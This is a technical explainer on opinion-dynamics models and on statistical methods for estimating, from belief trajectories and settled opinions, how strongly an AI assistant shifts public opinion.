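# Estimating how strongly an AI assistant shifts public opinion from observed belief trajectories

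## How opinion-averaging models define influence

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's views change as they encounter the views of others. Psychologists and statisticians built its classic models between the 1950s and the 1970s. The models represent an opinion as a number, such as 0 for complete opposition to a proposal and 1 for complete support, and track that number over time. The resulting sequence, for one person or for a group, is called a belief trajectory and written x(t). Many of the models assume that a person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they encounter now, with some sources counting more than others.

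AI assistants are now among the sources that can influence people's opinions. An assistant here is a deployed conversational system that many people consult, and its answers on a contested question can lean one way or the other. Averaging models can be used to quantify its influence. These models compute opinion trajectories from the weight of each source, so measuring an assistant's influence means working back from recorded trajectories to the weights. Before any statistical work, "influence" has to be defined, because the models contain several quantities that could reasonably be called that, and for the same assistant and the same two users, one can be ten times another.

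### Averaging and consensus

The standard rule is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974 for experts trying to merge their probability estimates. The psychologist John French had studied a special case in 1956 while seeking a mathematical account of social power. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) covers both.

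In the DeGroot model each person i gives every source j an influence weight wᵢⱼ, which is the share of i's next opinion that comes from j in one round of updating. No weight is negative, and each person's weights, including the one they keep for themselves, sum to one. The next opinion is

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t),

or x(t+1) = Wx(t) for the whole group at once, where W is the table of weights with one row per person.

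Repeat the step often enough and disagreement usually disappears. Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, gives sufficient conditions. A chain of attention must lead from every person to every other, and the lengths of the network's closed loops must have no common divisor above one, which is true as soon as anybody in such a network keeps some weight on their own opinion. While people still disagree, those at the extremes give some weight, directly or through others, to somebody more moderate, so the extremes draw in. Everyone ends at the same value,

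c₁x₁(0) + c₂x₂(0) + … + cₙxₙ(0),

which is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. The number cᵢ is person i's long-run influence. It satisfies c = cW: a person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives them.

Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate long-run influence for three people in a row. The middle person hears both neighbours, the outer two hear only the middle one, and each person divides their weight equally among themselves and those they hear. Their influences, in order, are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. None of these numbers appears in the weight matrix W, whose entries are all 1/2, 1/3 or 0. Even in a group this small, a person's influence on the final opinion differs from the weight a listener gives them in one round.

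Golub also states a result for people who start with independent, noisy estimates of some true value. As the population grows, their consensus approaches that value unless some small group keeps at least a fixed minimum weight in everyone else's opinions, either directly or through other people. Golub calls such a group prominent. A single assistant would be a prominent group of one if everyone gave it at least some fixed minimum weight, however large the population became.

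### Stubbornness

Complete agreement is a poor description of most societies. The psychologist Robert Abelson, who worked on a continuous-time version of the averaging rule in the 1960s, found it such a common outcome of the models that he asked what one would have to assume to get lasting division instead. An influential answer came from Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*. In their model people go on averaging, but the conditions that formed their first opinion never stop acting on them. In the form now usual,

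xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)].

Here xᵢ(0) is the person's innate opinion, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they give that opinion at every step. If λᵢ = 0 for everyone, the rule is the same as DeGroot's, and a person with λᵢ = 1 never changes their opinion.

If attention links everyone to everyone and at least one person has some stubbornness, opinions settle. They settle at x(∞) = Vx(0), with

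V = (I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹Λ,

where I is the identity matrix and Λ holds the stubbornness values on its diagonal. The inverse looks forbidding, but it is only a sum over routes: I + (I − Λ)W + [(I − Λ)W]² + … The first power of (I − Λ)W collects influence that passes directly from one person to another, the second collects influence that passes through one intermediary, and so on, with stubbornness thinning it out at every step. Each row of V sums to one. So everybody still ends at an average of the innate opinions, only it is a different average for each person, and disagreement lasts. Friedkin and Johnsen read the entry vᵢⱼ as the total effect of person j on person i, direct and indirect together.

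*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses θ for stubbornness, while Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for the opposite, a person's susceptibility to others. Anyone who carries a value of λ from one paper to another needs to check which of the two it measures.

The best-known test of whether these weights correspond to anything real is an experiment by Friedkin and Johnsen, described by Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues (2020) in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks*. Thirty groups of four people considered dilemmas about risk, such as how sure one should be of a high-return investment before choosing it over a safe one. The participants recorded an opinion between 0 and 1, talked for fifteen minutes, and recorded a final opinion. Each of them also distributed chips among the members of the group, themselves included, to show how much each had influenced them. With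 the chips as weights, the model's predictions came close to the final opinions. That is decent evidence for four people in a room, but it does not extend by itself to millions of people who each consult the same software alone. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, think that models of this kind have very limited implications for real life and are at most allegories. Researchers can use the averaging rule to estimate influence without believing it literally, but they should then show readers some check that it fits.

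### Adding the assistant

The simplest way to add an assistant to the model is to give it a row in W with weight 1 on itself. It then influences others, but nobody influences it. This is a fixed-opinion source, also called a "stubborn agent" in the literature and a "cheater" by Mossel and Tamuz. Its stance, z(t), is the opinion its answers express, here a constant z. The weight a person gives it is b.

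Models with fixed-opinion sources are much older than chatbots. A model by Taylor, which Proskurnikov and Tempo present as a forerunner of Friedkin and Johnsen's, has "communication sources" such as mass media that broadcast unchanging opinions to people who otherwise average one another's opinions. If there is only one fixed source, nobody else is stubborn, and everyone hears the source directly or through others, all opinions converge to its position. Consensus is impossible if two fixed sources disagree. A person who gives weight b to an assistant whose opinion is 1, weight n to a newspaper whose opinion is 0, and the remaining weight to their own current opinion ends up at b/(b + n), which depends on the ratio of the two weights, not their size.

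Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, studied the same situation with random meetings between pairs of people instead of simultaneous rounds. When the fixed sources disagree, individual opinions in their model never settle but keep fluctuating around stable averages. This can mislead an estimator, because a person's opinion can keep moving for years even though no source has changed its stance and nobody has changed their weights.

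Treating an assistant's opinion as fixed assumes that the public's beliefs don't affect it. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues call this a first approximation even for media and parties, and it may be a worse one for systems that developers retrain on what people write. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead models an AI that has no opinion of its own. In each round, the AI's output keeps a share ρ of its previous value and takes the rest from a weighted average of the population's current beliefs, and people then put some weight on that output. The consensus is still an average of what people originally believed, and the AI changes only how much each person's original beliefs count. Because the AI has no stance z towards which it pulls everyone, "influence" has to mean the difference between the consensus with the AI and the consensus without it. The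 fixed-opinion model is cruder, but it distinguishes the possible meanings of influence more clearly.

### Three meanings of "how strongly"

**The one-round influence weight** is b. Other things equal, one round with the assistant moves a person at x by b(z − x). In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, stubbornness reduces the assistant's share of the next opinion to (1 − λ)b, so a reported estimate should specify whether it is b or (1 − λ)b.

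An influence weight also depends on the length of a round. Suppose someone listens only to themselves and to the assistant, with b = 0.1 per day and no stubbornness. They close a tenth of the remaining gap between their opinion and the assistant's each day, so in a week they close 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent, of the initial gap. The assistant's influence weight is therefore 0.1 in daily data and about 0.52 in weekly data. Friedkin and Johnsen allow the periods in their model to be of unequal length, which suits a theory of discussion, but anyone fitting the model to survey waves has to specify how much time each round covers.

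**Long-run influence** is the weight of the assistant's stance in people's final opinions, after friends have talked to each other. For one person, it is the assistant's entry in that person's row of V. For a population, it is the average of those entries. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) defines the same measure for each member of a network, to capture how much their inner opinion contributes to average public opinion. People who never use the assistant can have a positive entry because they know people who do.

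The long-run figure can be far larger than the one-round figure or somewhat smaller. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, derive the relation for an AI that edits or explains the posts people exchange. They show that, if its edits pull every post a fixed fraction of the way towards some neutral point, the AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" with a constant opinion. Write b for that fraction and z for the neutral point. Suppose everyone has the same stubbornness λ and each person receives as much weight in total as they give. Then the average opinion ends up shifted by

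(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)b) × b(z − x̄(0)),

where x̄(0) is the average innate opinion and b(z − x̄(0)) is the bias that one pass of editing introduces. With b = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 the multiplier is about 4.7. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.9, so the network slightly dampens the bias. And as λ falls to zero the multiplier approaches 1/b, which cancels the b beside it: the shift becomes z − x̄(0), whatever the weight.

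Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, mainly a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing behaviour measured from an open-weight Google model. When 60 percent of users had the model edit their posts, average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-pass bias. The researchers drew users' innate opinions and stubbornness at random, so 8.9 is a result the mechanism can produce under favourable settings, not an estimate of what happened on Twitter.

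**The counterfactual shift** is the difference between actual opinion and what opinion would have been without the assistant. It is closest to what most people mean when they ask how strongly an assistant shifts opinion, and it matches the definition that Ravazzi and colleagues adopt from earlier work, in which influence is a causal effect of one actor on another. It also requires an account of what people would have done instead, which b and V do not contain. If a person would have given the same weight to a replacement with stance r, the assistant's effect in one round is b(z − r). If a heavily used assistant gives the same answers as the search engine it replaced, b is large but the shift is zero.

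Published models measure the AI's effect against different comparisons, sometimes implicitly. In the no-AI case of Tsirtsis and colleagues, people hear each other's unedited words, so the AI's weight goes back to their neighbours. The direction of each person's shift then depends on whether the AI's neutral point lies above or below what those neighbours would have said. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues show that the choice of comparison can even change whether an AI is judged helpful or harmful. They measure learning by how close the consensus comes to the truth. In their model with two topics, specialised local sources, such as community newspapers, always improve learning compared with having no such sources. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, so a global AI can look harmful compared with local sources even when it looks helpful compared with none.

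### Two people and an assistant

An example with two people, A and B, shows that the three quantities can differ. Both start with an opinion of 0, and the assistant's opinion stays at 1. A gives a weight of 0.6 to their own opinion, 0.3 to B's and 0.1 to the assistant's. B has never used the assistant and gives a weight of 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.2 to A's.

Without stubbornness, A is at 0.1 and B is still at 0 after one round. After two, A is at 0.16 and B, now influenced by A, is at 0.02. By round ten they have reached 0.39 and 0.26, and both eventually converge to 1. They would also converge to 1 if the assistant's weight were halved to 0.05 and A's self-weight raised to 0.65, or with any other assistant weight above zero. This is because B's opinion stops changing only when it equals A's, and A's, once equal to B's, stops changing only at the assistant's stance. An observer who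 knows only the end point therefore cannot recover the weight. But the weight does affect the speed of convergence. The remaining distance halves about every 19 rounds with the original weight and about every 36 with the smaller one, which gives regression on tracked opinions information about the weight.

Then give both people a stubbornness of 0.5. Their innate opinions are 0, so those terms vanish and the resting points solve

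x_A = 0.5(0.6x_A + 0.3x_B + 0.1) and x_B = 0.5(0.2x_A + 0.8x_B).

The second equation gives x_B = x_A/6. Substituting this into the first gives x_A = 0.05/0.675, or about 0.074, so x_B is about 0.012. With the halved weight, A ends near 0.038.

| Stubbornness | Weight on assistant | A after 10 rounds | A ends at | B ends at | Shift in A's end point if a newspaper at 0.8 would take the assistant's place |
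|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.388 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The assistant's one-round weight is 0.1 in both the first and third rows, but its long-run influence is 1 in the first row and 0.074 on A in the third. In the third row, 0.741 of A's final opinion comes from A's own innate view and 0.185 from B's. The assistant's long-run influence on B is 0.012, all of it through A.

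Everyone starts at 0 and the assistant's opinion is 1, so the end points in the table are also the counterfactual shifts if, without the assistant, A would have given the assistant's weight to their own opinion. If A would have given that weight to a newspaper at 0.8 instead, the shift is four fifths smaller. If A would have used a rival assistant with the same stance, the shift is zero.

Stubbornness makes resting opinions useful to an estimator, but they are still ambiguous. The halved weight combined with a stubbornness just under 0.3 also leaves A at 0.074, so A's resting opinion alone is not enough to distinguish that case from the third row.

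### What an estimator sees

Every number in the example came from a known W, but a real estimator has to infer W from observed opinions, which are less complete. Panel surveys, which return to the same respondents, give individual trajectories with months between the points. Ordinary polls give only the trajectory of a group average. Social media posts are plentiful and dated, but they record what people publish, which may differ from what they think, and assistants now help write them. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told the Google model to improve posts while preserving their meaning, it still shifted the expressed opinion in a consistent direction on every topic they tested, towards "in favour" on all of them except atheism. A drift in posts can therefore reflect changes in wording even when nobody's opinion has changed.

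The company that runs the assistant keeps the conversations, so an outsider does not know what stance the answers took, or whether, how often and on which questions each person consulted the assistant. Having people hand out chips to report influence cannot fill this gap, because Ravazzi and colleagues consider the method inapplicable to large groups and online networks, where influence has to be inferred from data. The method might work badly even with a willing sample, because much political use of AI does not resemble a debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of several collections of conversations, found that looking up information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5 percent of users' political turns. Someone who asked for help with a letter to a tax office may not remember the exchange as having influenced them.

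A survey of A and B would produce two columns of numbers, both rising from 0, with A's slightly ahead. A reader couldn't tell from these numbers that A uses the assistant and B has never opened it.

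## Estimating influence weights from opinions tracked over time

Simple arithmetic can separate A from B if the records are perfect. Take the version of the example without stubbornness, and suppose an analyst knows that the assistant's stance is 1 and reads both opinions after every round. A's first four opinions are 0, 0.1, 0.16 and 0.202, and B's are 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.048. Each new opinion of A's mixes A's last opinion, B's last opinion and the assistant's stance in unknown proportions, so three rounds give three equations:

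0.1 = w_A × 0 + w_B × 0 + b × 1

0.16 = w_A × 0.1 + w_B × 0 + b × 1

0.202 = w_A × 0.16 + w_B × 0.02 + b × 1

The first equation gives b = 0.1, the second then gives w_A = 0.6, and the third gives w_B = 0.3. The same steps for B give weights of 0.2 on A's opinion, 0.8 on B's own opinion and 0 on the assistant's.

The calculation is sensitive to small errors in the readings. If a survey rounds answers to the nearest hundredth, 0.202 becomes 0.20, and the estimate of A's weight on B drops from 0.3 to 0.2. With real data, the analyst collects many more readings and fits a regression instead of solving the equations exactly.

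### The regression

For n people observed over T rounds, put the opinion vectors x(0), …, x(T−1) side by side in a table X_now, and the vectors x(1), …, x(T) in a table X_next. The DeGroot model then says that X_next = W X_now. Li, He and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Resistant Topology Inference in Consensus Networks*, study how to stop outsiders from working out who listens to whom in a network. The outsider's tool in their paper is ordinary least squares:

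Ŵ = X_next X_now⁺,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists for any table. When no W fits exactly, this formula gives one with the smallest total squared error.

Plain least squares can return negative weights, or weights that do not sum to one. To keep to the averaging model, the analyst instead chooses each person's weights to minimise

Σₜ [xᵢ(t+1) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t)]², with every wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

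An analyst can estimate each person's influence weights separately, and so can study a sample of people without tracking the whole population, as Friedkin (2018) points out in *Scale-free interpersonal influences on opinions in complex systems*. The analyst still has to track everyone the sampled people listen to. For the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the analyst adds the person's innate opinion as one more regressor. Its coefficient is λᵢ, the coefficient on person j's opinion is (1 − λᵢ)wᵢⱼ, and all the coefficients sum to one.

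Researchers disagree about whether to require that influence weights be non-negative and sum to one. De, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2014), in *Learning a Linear Influence Model from Transient Opinion Dynamics*, drop both constraints, because someone who knows that a friend has the opposite taste in films may move away from the friend's opinion. Friedkin's view is, in effect, that people in groups hardly ever do this. Under the constraints, nobody can end up outside the range of opinions the group started with, and in experiments only one final opinion in 1,000 did so in four-person groups and one in 288 in three-person groups. Pairs produced more exceptions, which matters here because a conversation with an assistant involves two parties. It makes sense to fit the model both ways, because a constrained fit gives a weight of zero both to an assistant that people ignore and to one that repels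 them, while an unconstrained fit can tell the two apart.

### When the data fix a single answer

A quantity is identifiable if perfect, unlimited data of the given kind would fix it at a single value. Li and colleagues show that the weights in the unconstrained regression are identifiable exactly when X_now has rank n, meaning that it contains n opinion vectors of which none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least n rounds. It also depends on the starting opinions, because some patterns in them persist through every later round. In the row of three people from the previous section, suppose the two outer people start with the same opinion. They hear the same neighbour and give the same weights, so they agree in every later round. However long the record, the data then determine that the middle person gives the two of them 2/3 in total, but not how that 2/3 divides between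 them.

In the extreme case of consensus, every possible W fits the data. When everyone holds the opinion c, the model reduces to c times the sum of the weights equals c, which already follows from the sum-to-one constraint. The data also become less informative well before full agreement. If two people start 0.5 apart and each gives the other a weight of 0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.4 of its size each round. After five rounds it is about 0.005, too small to register on a 100-point scale. The informative rounds are therefore the early ones, which for an assistant means the period just after people start using it.

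Opinions on several topics can make up for a short record. If the same people also discuss a second and a third question, and start from a different pattern of disagreement on each, the analyst can place all the trajectories in the same two tables and raise the rank. This assumes that people give the same weights on every topic. Ravazzi and colleagues describe a looser assumption, in which who listens to whom stays the same but the weights differ by topic. That seems safer for an assistant, since a person may trust it on tax rules and ignore it on abortion.

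### Using sparsity

A panel of 1,000 people with six survey waves gives five transitions per topic from which to estimate 1,000 unknown weights per person. No realistic number of topics would provide enough data, so analysts rely on sparsity, meaning that most people listen to few others and most weights are zero.

The data for one person's regression has one column per possible source and one row per round and topic. If the person gives weight to at most k sources, then by a standard condition that Ravazzi and colleagues cite, at most one set of weights this sparse fits the data when every choice of 2k columns is linearly independent. That can hold with far fewer than n rows. Searching through every combination of sources would take too long, so in practice the analyst minimises the sum of the absolute weights on other people, while requiring every predicted opinion to be within some tolerance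 of the recorded one. For a related problem, in which the analyst has only people's first and settled opinions on each topic, the survey reports that the number of topics needed grows with d log n, where d is the largest number of sources anyone has and log n only doubles when the number of people goes from a thousand to a million.

An assistant reduces sparsity only slightly, because it adds one non-zero weight to each user's row however many users it has. But the penalty will tend to make the fit understate the assistant's weight, b, unless the analyst exempts the assistant from it. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so penalising the weights on others can only move weight back to the person's own current or innate opinion.

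Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to let the influence between two people depend on their attributes, such as demography or expertise, instead of estimating each link separately. De, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning Linear Influence Models in Social Networks from Transient Opinion Dynamics* and found, to their surprise, that the smaller model predicted opinions better. For an assistant, this would mean estimating a single b for each type of user. Self-weights probably need to vary too. In *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (2026), the model that came closest to real online opinion data made a person's tendency to keep an opinion depend on their number of connections.

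### What fits to real opinions found

In *Inferring Private Network Structure from Public Opinions in Two Layer Opinion Dynamics*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated opinions without noise on a real trust network of 4,784 people and used the algebra to recover the weights almost to the limit of computer precision. Results on real opinions are more mixed.

The 2014 paper by De and colleagues used posts from Reddit and Twitter, along with data from three games in which volunteers formed opinions only by talking to assigned neighbours. Its fitted models predicted opinions with errors 2 to 15 times smaller than those of older models, including DeGroot's. This is good evidence that fitting weights to data improves forecasts, but weaker evidence that the weights are right, because nobody knows the true weights on Reddit, and very different weights can give similar forecasts when people's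 opinions move together.

*Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared influence models on 15 datasets, from laboratory estimation tasks to votes in the US Congress and social media. In the paper's model, a person picks one source at a time and then either responds to it or ignores it, and the analyst sees neither step. Allowing for these unseen steps improved predictions on 14 of the 15 datasets. In simulations where people responded half the time, a model that assumed they always responded recovered only about half the true strength of influence.

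Whether that counts as an error depends on the question. If a user responds to an assistant on half of all occasions and then moves a fifth of the way towards it, a regression coefficient of 0.1 is correct as an average, which is what matters for public opinion. But it understates how persuasive the assistant is when the user responds. The response rate also varied with the source. In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.81 for sources labelled 80 percent reliable and 0.45 for sources labelled 20 percent reliable. They follow common practice and remove cases in which an opinion did not change, which made up 56 to 60 percent of the total in one set of experiments. Anyone using their estimates to calculate the effect on a whole population has to put those cases back.

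On VKontakte, a Russian social network, none of their influence models predicted changes in users' political stance better than a random walk, which ignores friends. They also state that their model cannot support causal claims about influence in any of the datasets.

The most discouraging result comes from *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (Moor-Smith and Carpentras, 2026), which fitted four models to earlier rounds of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later rounds on six questions, including British attitudes to immigration and Finnish satisfaction with democracy. No model consistently beat the prediction that nothing would change. The fitting procedure mostly chose parameters that switched interaction off, although it worked on simulated data with moderate noise. None of the four was the DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen model, and the survey interviews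 new respondents in each round, so the models were fitted only to the overall spread of opinion. The result therefore does not rule out a regression on a true panel. "No change" is the case W = I, in which everyone has a self-weight of 1 and the assistant has a weight of 0. If a fitted model cannot predict new data better than that, its estimate of b deserves little trust.

Even a correct model can reduce prediction error only so far. *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) tested a linear averaging model on online group experiments and estimated the smallest prediction error that any model could reach. Thompson and colleagues report that the experimenters gave participants the same stimulus twice and found that people's own inconsistency accounted for nearly two thirds of the prediction error. In 14 of Thompson's 15 datasets, very large changes of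 opinion were also more common than they would be under the bell curve implicit in least squares. A few people with very large changes can therefore strongly affect an ordinary regression's estimate of b, so a fit that minimises absolute errors is a useful check.

### Adding the assistant as a regressor

In the opening example the assistant was one more column in the regression, with the value 1 in every round. That was enough because nobody was stubborn. With stubbornness, write uᵢ for person i's innate opinion, βᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)bᵢ for the assistant's share of the next opinion, and aᵢⱼ for person j's share. The model is

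xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢuᵢ + βᵢz(t) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t),

and the shares λᵢ, βᵢ and all the aᵢⱼ sum to one.

If the stance z(t) moves during the study, βᵢ is the coefficient on it. If the stance is constant, then λᵢuᵢ and βᵢz are both constants, and the regression returns only their total, kᵢ. The analyst also knows Sᵢ, the sum of the coefficients on people's opinions, so λᵢ + βᵢ = 1 − Sᵢ. Combining the two equations gives

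βᵢ = [kᵢ − (1 − Sᵢ)uᵢ] / (z − uᵢ).

To use this formula, the analyst needs to know both the assistant's stance and the person's innate opinion. The formula also fails when the two are equal, because the person's opinion is then the same with or without the assistant's influence.

Person A shows how much the estimate of β depends on knowing the innate opinion and the stance. With a stubbornness of 0.5, A's coefficients are 0.3 on A's own opinion and 0.15 on B's, and the constant is 0.05. Suppose that other events disturb opinions often enough for the analyst to recover these numbers exactly. If the analyst knows that A's innate opinion was 0 and that the stance is 1, the formula gives the correct β of 0.05. Without the innate opinion, every β from 0 to 0.05 fits equally well, because an A who never uses the assistant and has an innate opinion of 0.091 would produce the same record. If the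 analyst first surveys A after A has settled at 0.074 and treats that answer as the innate opinion, the estimate is 0.01, a fifth of the true value. If the analyst has the correct innate opinion but puts the stance at 0.5 instead of 1, the estimate doubles to 0.10.

A standard way to avoid estimating innate opinions is to regress changes in opinion on earlier changes, as Wu and colleagues do, because subtracting one round from the next removes every constant term. Here that would also remove the assistant's term. The regression could still estimate the coefficients of 0.3 and 0.15, and therefore the total λ + β = 0.55, but not λ and β separately.

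The remedy is survey data on the same people and the same question from before those people first consulted the assistant, but few analysts will have it. Once an assistant is in wide use, a new panel consists largely of people who already use it, and the people who don't are unusual in other ways. Many non-users have also been influenced by it through friends, as B has, so their first answers are no longer innate opinions either. The European Social Survey goes back to 2002, long before today's assistants, but its respondents change, so it can supply a baseline for a country but not for a person. For a question that arose only recently, such as one about a new law, no earlier answers exist.

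Data on several topics offer a partial substitute. If the assistant's stance varies across topics, the analyst can regress a person's constant k on that stance. The slope is β, provided that the person's innate opinions are unrelated to the assistant's stances. This assumption would be hard to defend for an assistant whose answers resemble common opinion.

### Readings that skip rounds

So far each reading has followed a single round of updating. Surveys run on their own calendar. If people update twice between waves, the regression recovers W² instead of W, and different networks can have the same W². Let two people each put weight a on the other and 1 − a on themselves. Over two rounds the weight on the other person is 2a(1 − a), which is 0.32 for a = 0.2 and also for a = 0.8. Both networks give the matrix

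| | First person now | Second person now |
|---|---|---|
| First person two rounds later | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Second person two rounds later | 0.32 | 0.68 |

With a = 0.8 the two people overshoot and swap sides every round, but a survey taken every second round doesn't show this. No amount of such data would separate the two cases, and the usual constraints don't help because both networks satisfy them. An analyst can rule out a = 0.8 by assuming that people give themselves more than half the weight. But the number of rounds between readings is usually unknown too. The same matrix fits a = 0.32 if there is one round between readings, and a of about 0.11 if there are four.

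Skipped rounds also mix direct and indirect influence. In the example without stubbornness, suppose a survey records A's and B's opinions only after every tenth round. The regression then gives the assistant a weight of 0.39 for A and 0.26 for B, who has never opened it. These weights are correct as ten-round totals but badly misleading as signs of who uses the assistant. Skipped rounds also reduce sparsity, since B's weight is no longer zero, and in a connected network enough skipped rounds leave no zero weights.

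The gaps may not even be regular. De and colleagues (2014) point out that people may change their opinions much more often around an election, so one month between polls can contain many more updates than another. Ravazzi and colleagues say that fitting whole trajectories is often impracticable, both because interaction times are unknown and because losing one person's data can mean starting again.

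*Ergodic opinion dynamics over networks*, by Ravazzi, Hojjatinia and colleagues, offers a method for incomplete records. It assumes that people meet at random, so opinions keep fluctuating, as in the model by Acemoglu, Como and colleagues. The average product of two people's opinions a given number of rounds apart then determines the average product one round further apart, through a linear equation that contains the weights. The analyst estimates these averages from readings taken at random moments, corrects for the probability of observing each reading, and solves for the weights. The error shrinks with the square root of the record's length, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. The method therefore suits a long stream of posts better than a panel with six waves. It also requires the weights to stay the same throughout, which is a strong assumption while developers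 keep replacing their models. The constant term still absorbs the influence of an assistant whose stance doesn't change.

### Survey noise that resembles influence

People give slightly different answers to the same question on different days. The reliability of a survey question is the share of the variation in recorded answers that reflects real differences of opinion. Suppose the reliability is 0.8, and each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their own current opinion, with weight 0.95, and the assistant's, with weight 0.05. An analyst regresses the next recorded answer on the current one across many such people. This day-to-day variation adds to the spread of the current answers but does not carry over to the next ones, so the slope falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Estimating the assistant's weight as one minus the slope gives 0.24, nearly five times the true value. If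 nobody's opinion moved, the slope would be 0.8, and the same calculation would give an assistant with no influence a weight of 0.20. A larger sample would make the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it.

This error can be detected because noise makes extreme answers drift back towards the average, so the false influence pulls towards average opinion rather than towards the assistant's stance. If the average opinion is 0.4 and the assistant's stance is 1, the regression's constant is 0.126. Dividing that by the estimated weight of 0.24 gives an implied stance of about 0.53 for the source of influence. A large gap between the implied stance and the one the assistant actually expresses suggests that much of the estimated weight comes from noise.

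Using the assistant's known stance in the fit makes the estimated weight more accurate. If true opinions have a standard deviation of 0.2, regressing each person's change on their distance from the stance, with no constant, gives a weight of 0.073 instead of 0.24. Group averages are more accurate still, because the errors cancel out. Average opinion rises from 0.40 to 0.43, which is 0.05 of the distance to the stance at 1 and gives the correct weight of 0.05. But this method attributes the whole change in the average to the assistant, even if something else caused part of it.

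A third survey wave lets researchers correct the slope without knowing the stance. The slope over two rounds is 0.95² × 0.8 = 0.722, and dividing this by the one-round slope of 0.76 gives 0.95. The correction requires that errors are independent between waves and that people have no lasting differences in innate opinion, since such differences push the ratio towards one and hide real influence.

In a regression with several people, noise also shifts estimated weight from one person to another. Friends tend to have similar opinions, so a friend's recorded answer can supply information about a person's true opinion that is missing from the person's own noisy answer, and the regression overestimates the friend's influence. With one person and one source, the error can be obvious. Friedkin calculates self-weight as one minus the ratio of the person's change to their distance from the source,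 and notes that poor measurement can put the result outside the possible range. For example, someone who moves from 0.40 to 0.38 while listening to an assistant at 1 has a calculated self-weight of 1.03.

Coarse questions also lose information. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) considers surveys that record only whether an opinion is above a threshold, commonly 0.5. Without stubbornness, A would answer "no" for fifteen rounds and "yes" from the sixteenth on, so the switch would be the only informative moment in a long record.

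Social media posts avoid the long gaps between survey waves but introduce a different ambiguity. Wu and colleagues model public and private opinions separately and show that a regression on public statements leaves up to two possible interpretations of each person, because the persistence of private belief and the persistence of public expression can be swapped in the equations. With noiseless data, the opening rounds of a trajectory are enough to identify the correct one for almost every starting point, as long as people stay somewhat attached to their initial private opinions. In the exceptional cases, two networks produce identical public statements forever. In their two-person example, one person's effect on the other's private opinion is positive in one network and negative in the other.

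## Estimating influence from opinions that have settled

Estimating influence by regression on tracked opinions requires knowing how many rounds of updating separate one reading from the next, which surveys rarely reveal. *Active Sensing of Social Networks* (Wai, Scaglione and Leshem, 2016) avoids this problem by using only opinions that have stopped changing. The method works when the group contains fixed-opinion sources that disagree with one another, because people then settle at different points depending on whom they listen to. The paper compares this to radar, with the sources' stances as the signal and everyone else's settled opinions as the echo. In an ordinary DeGroot group, settled opinions can't be used this way because everyone ends in agreement, which fits any set of weights.

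### From weights to settled opinions

Let y be the opinions of the ordinary people and z the stances of the fixed sources. The table B holds the weights people give the sources, and D holds the weights they give themselves and one another. An assistant is one column of B, and a person's entry in that column is their b. One round of updating is

y(t+1) = Dy(t) + Bz.

Once opinions have settled, y(t+1) and y(t) are the same, so y − Dy = Bz and

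y = (I − D)⁻¹Bz.

The inverse (I − D)⁻¹ exists if every ordinary person hears a source, directly or through others. The equation no longer contains people's starting opinions or time. Each entry of the matrix G = (I − D)⁻¹B is a source's long-run influence on one person, and each row sums to one.

*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) describes G using a random walk. The walk starts at one person and repeatedly jumps to someone or something the current person listens to, chosen with probability equal to its weight, until it reaches a fixed source. The probability of ending at a particular source is that source's long-run influence on the starting person.

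### The regression over topics

One topic gives one settled opinion per person, which is too little to estimate a row of weights. The analyst therefore collects settled opinions on K topics, puts them side by side in a table Y, does the same with the sources' stances in a table Z, and chooses B and D to minimise

‖(I − D)Y − BZ‖².

This is the total squared gap between each person's settled opinion and the average of what they hear. The weights must meet the usual constraints and be the same on every topic. For one person, the calculation is the familiar regression on other people's opinions and the sources' stances, with one row per topic instead of one per round.

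Wai and colleagues require at least as many topics as sources. Suppose three sources hold opinions of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a person settles at 0.5. The person might follow only the middle source or follow the outer two equally. A second topic on which the sources hold opinions of 0, 1 and 0 distinguishes the two cases, because the person would settle at 1 in the first and at 0 in the second.

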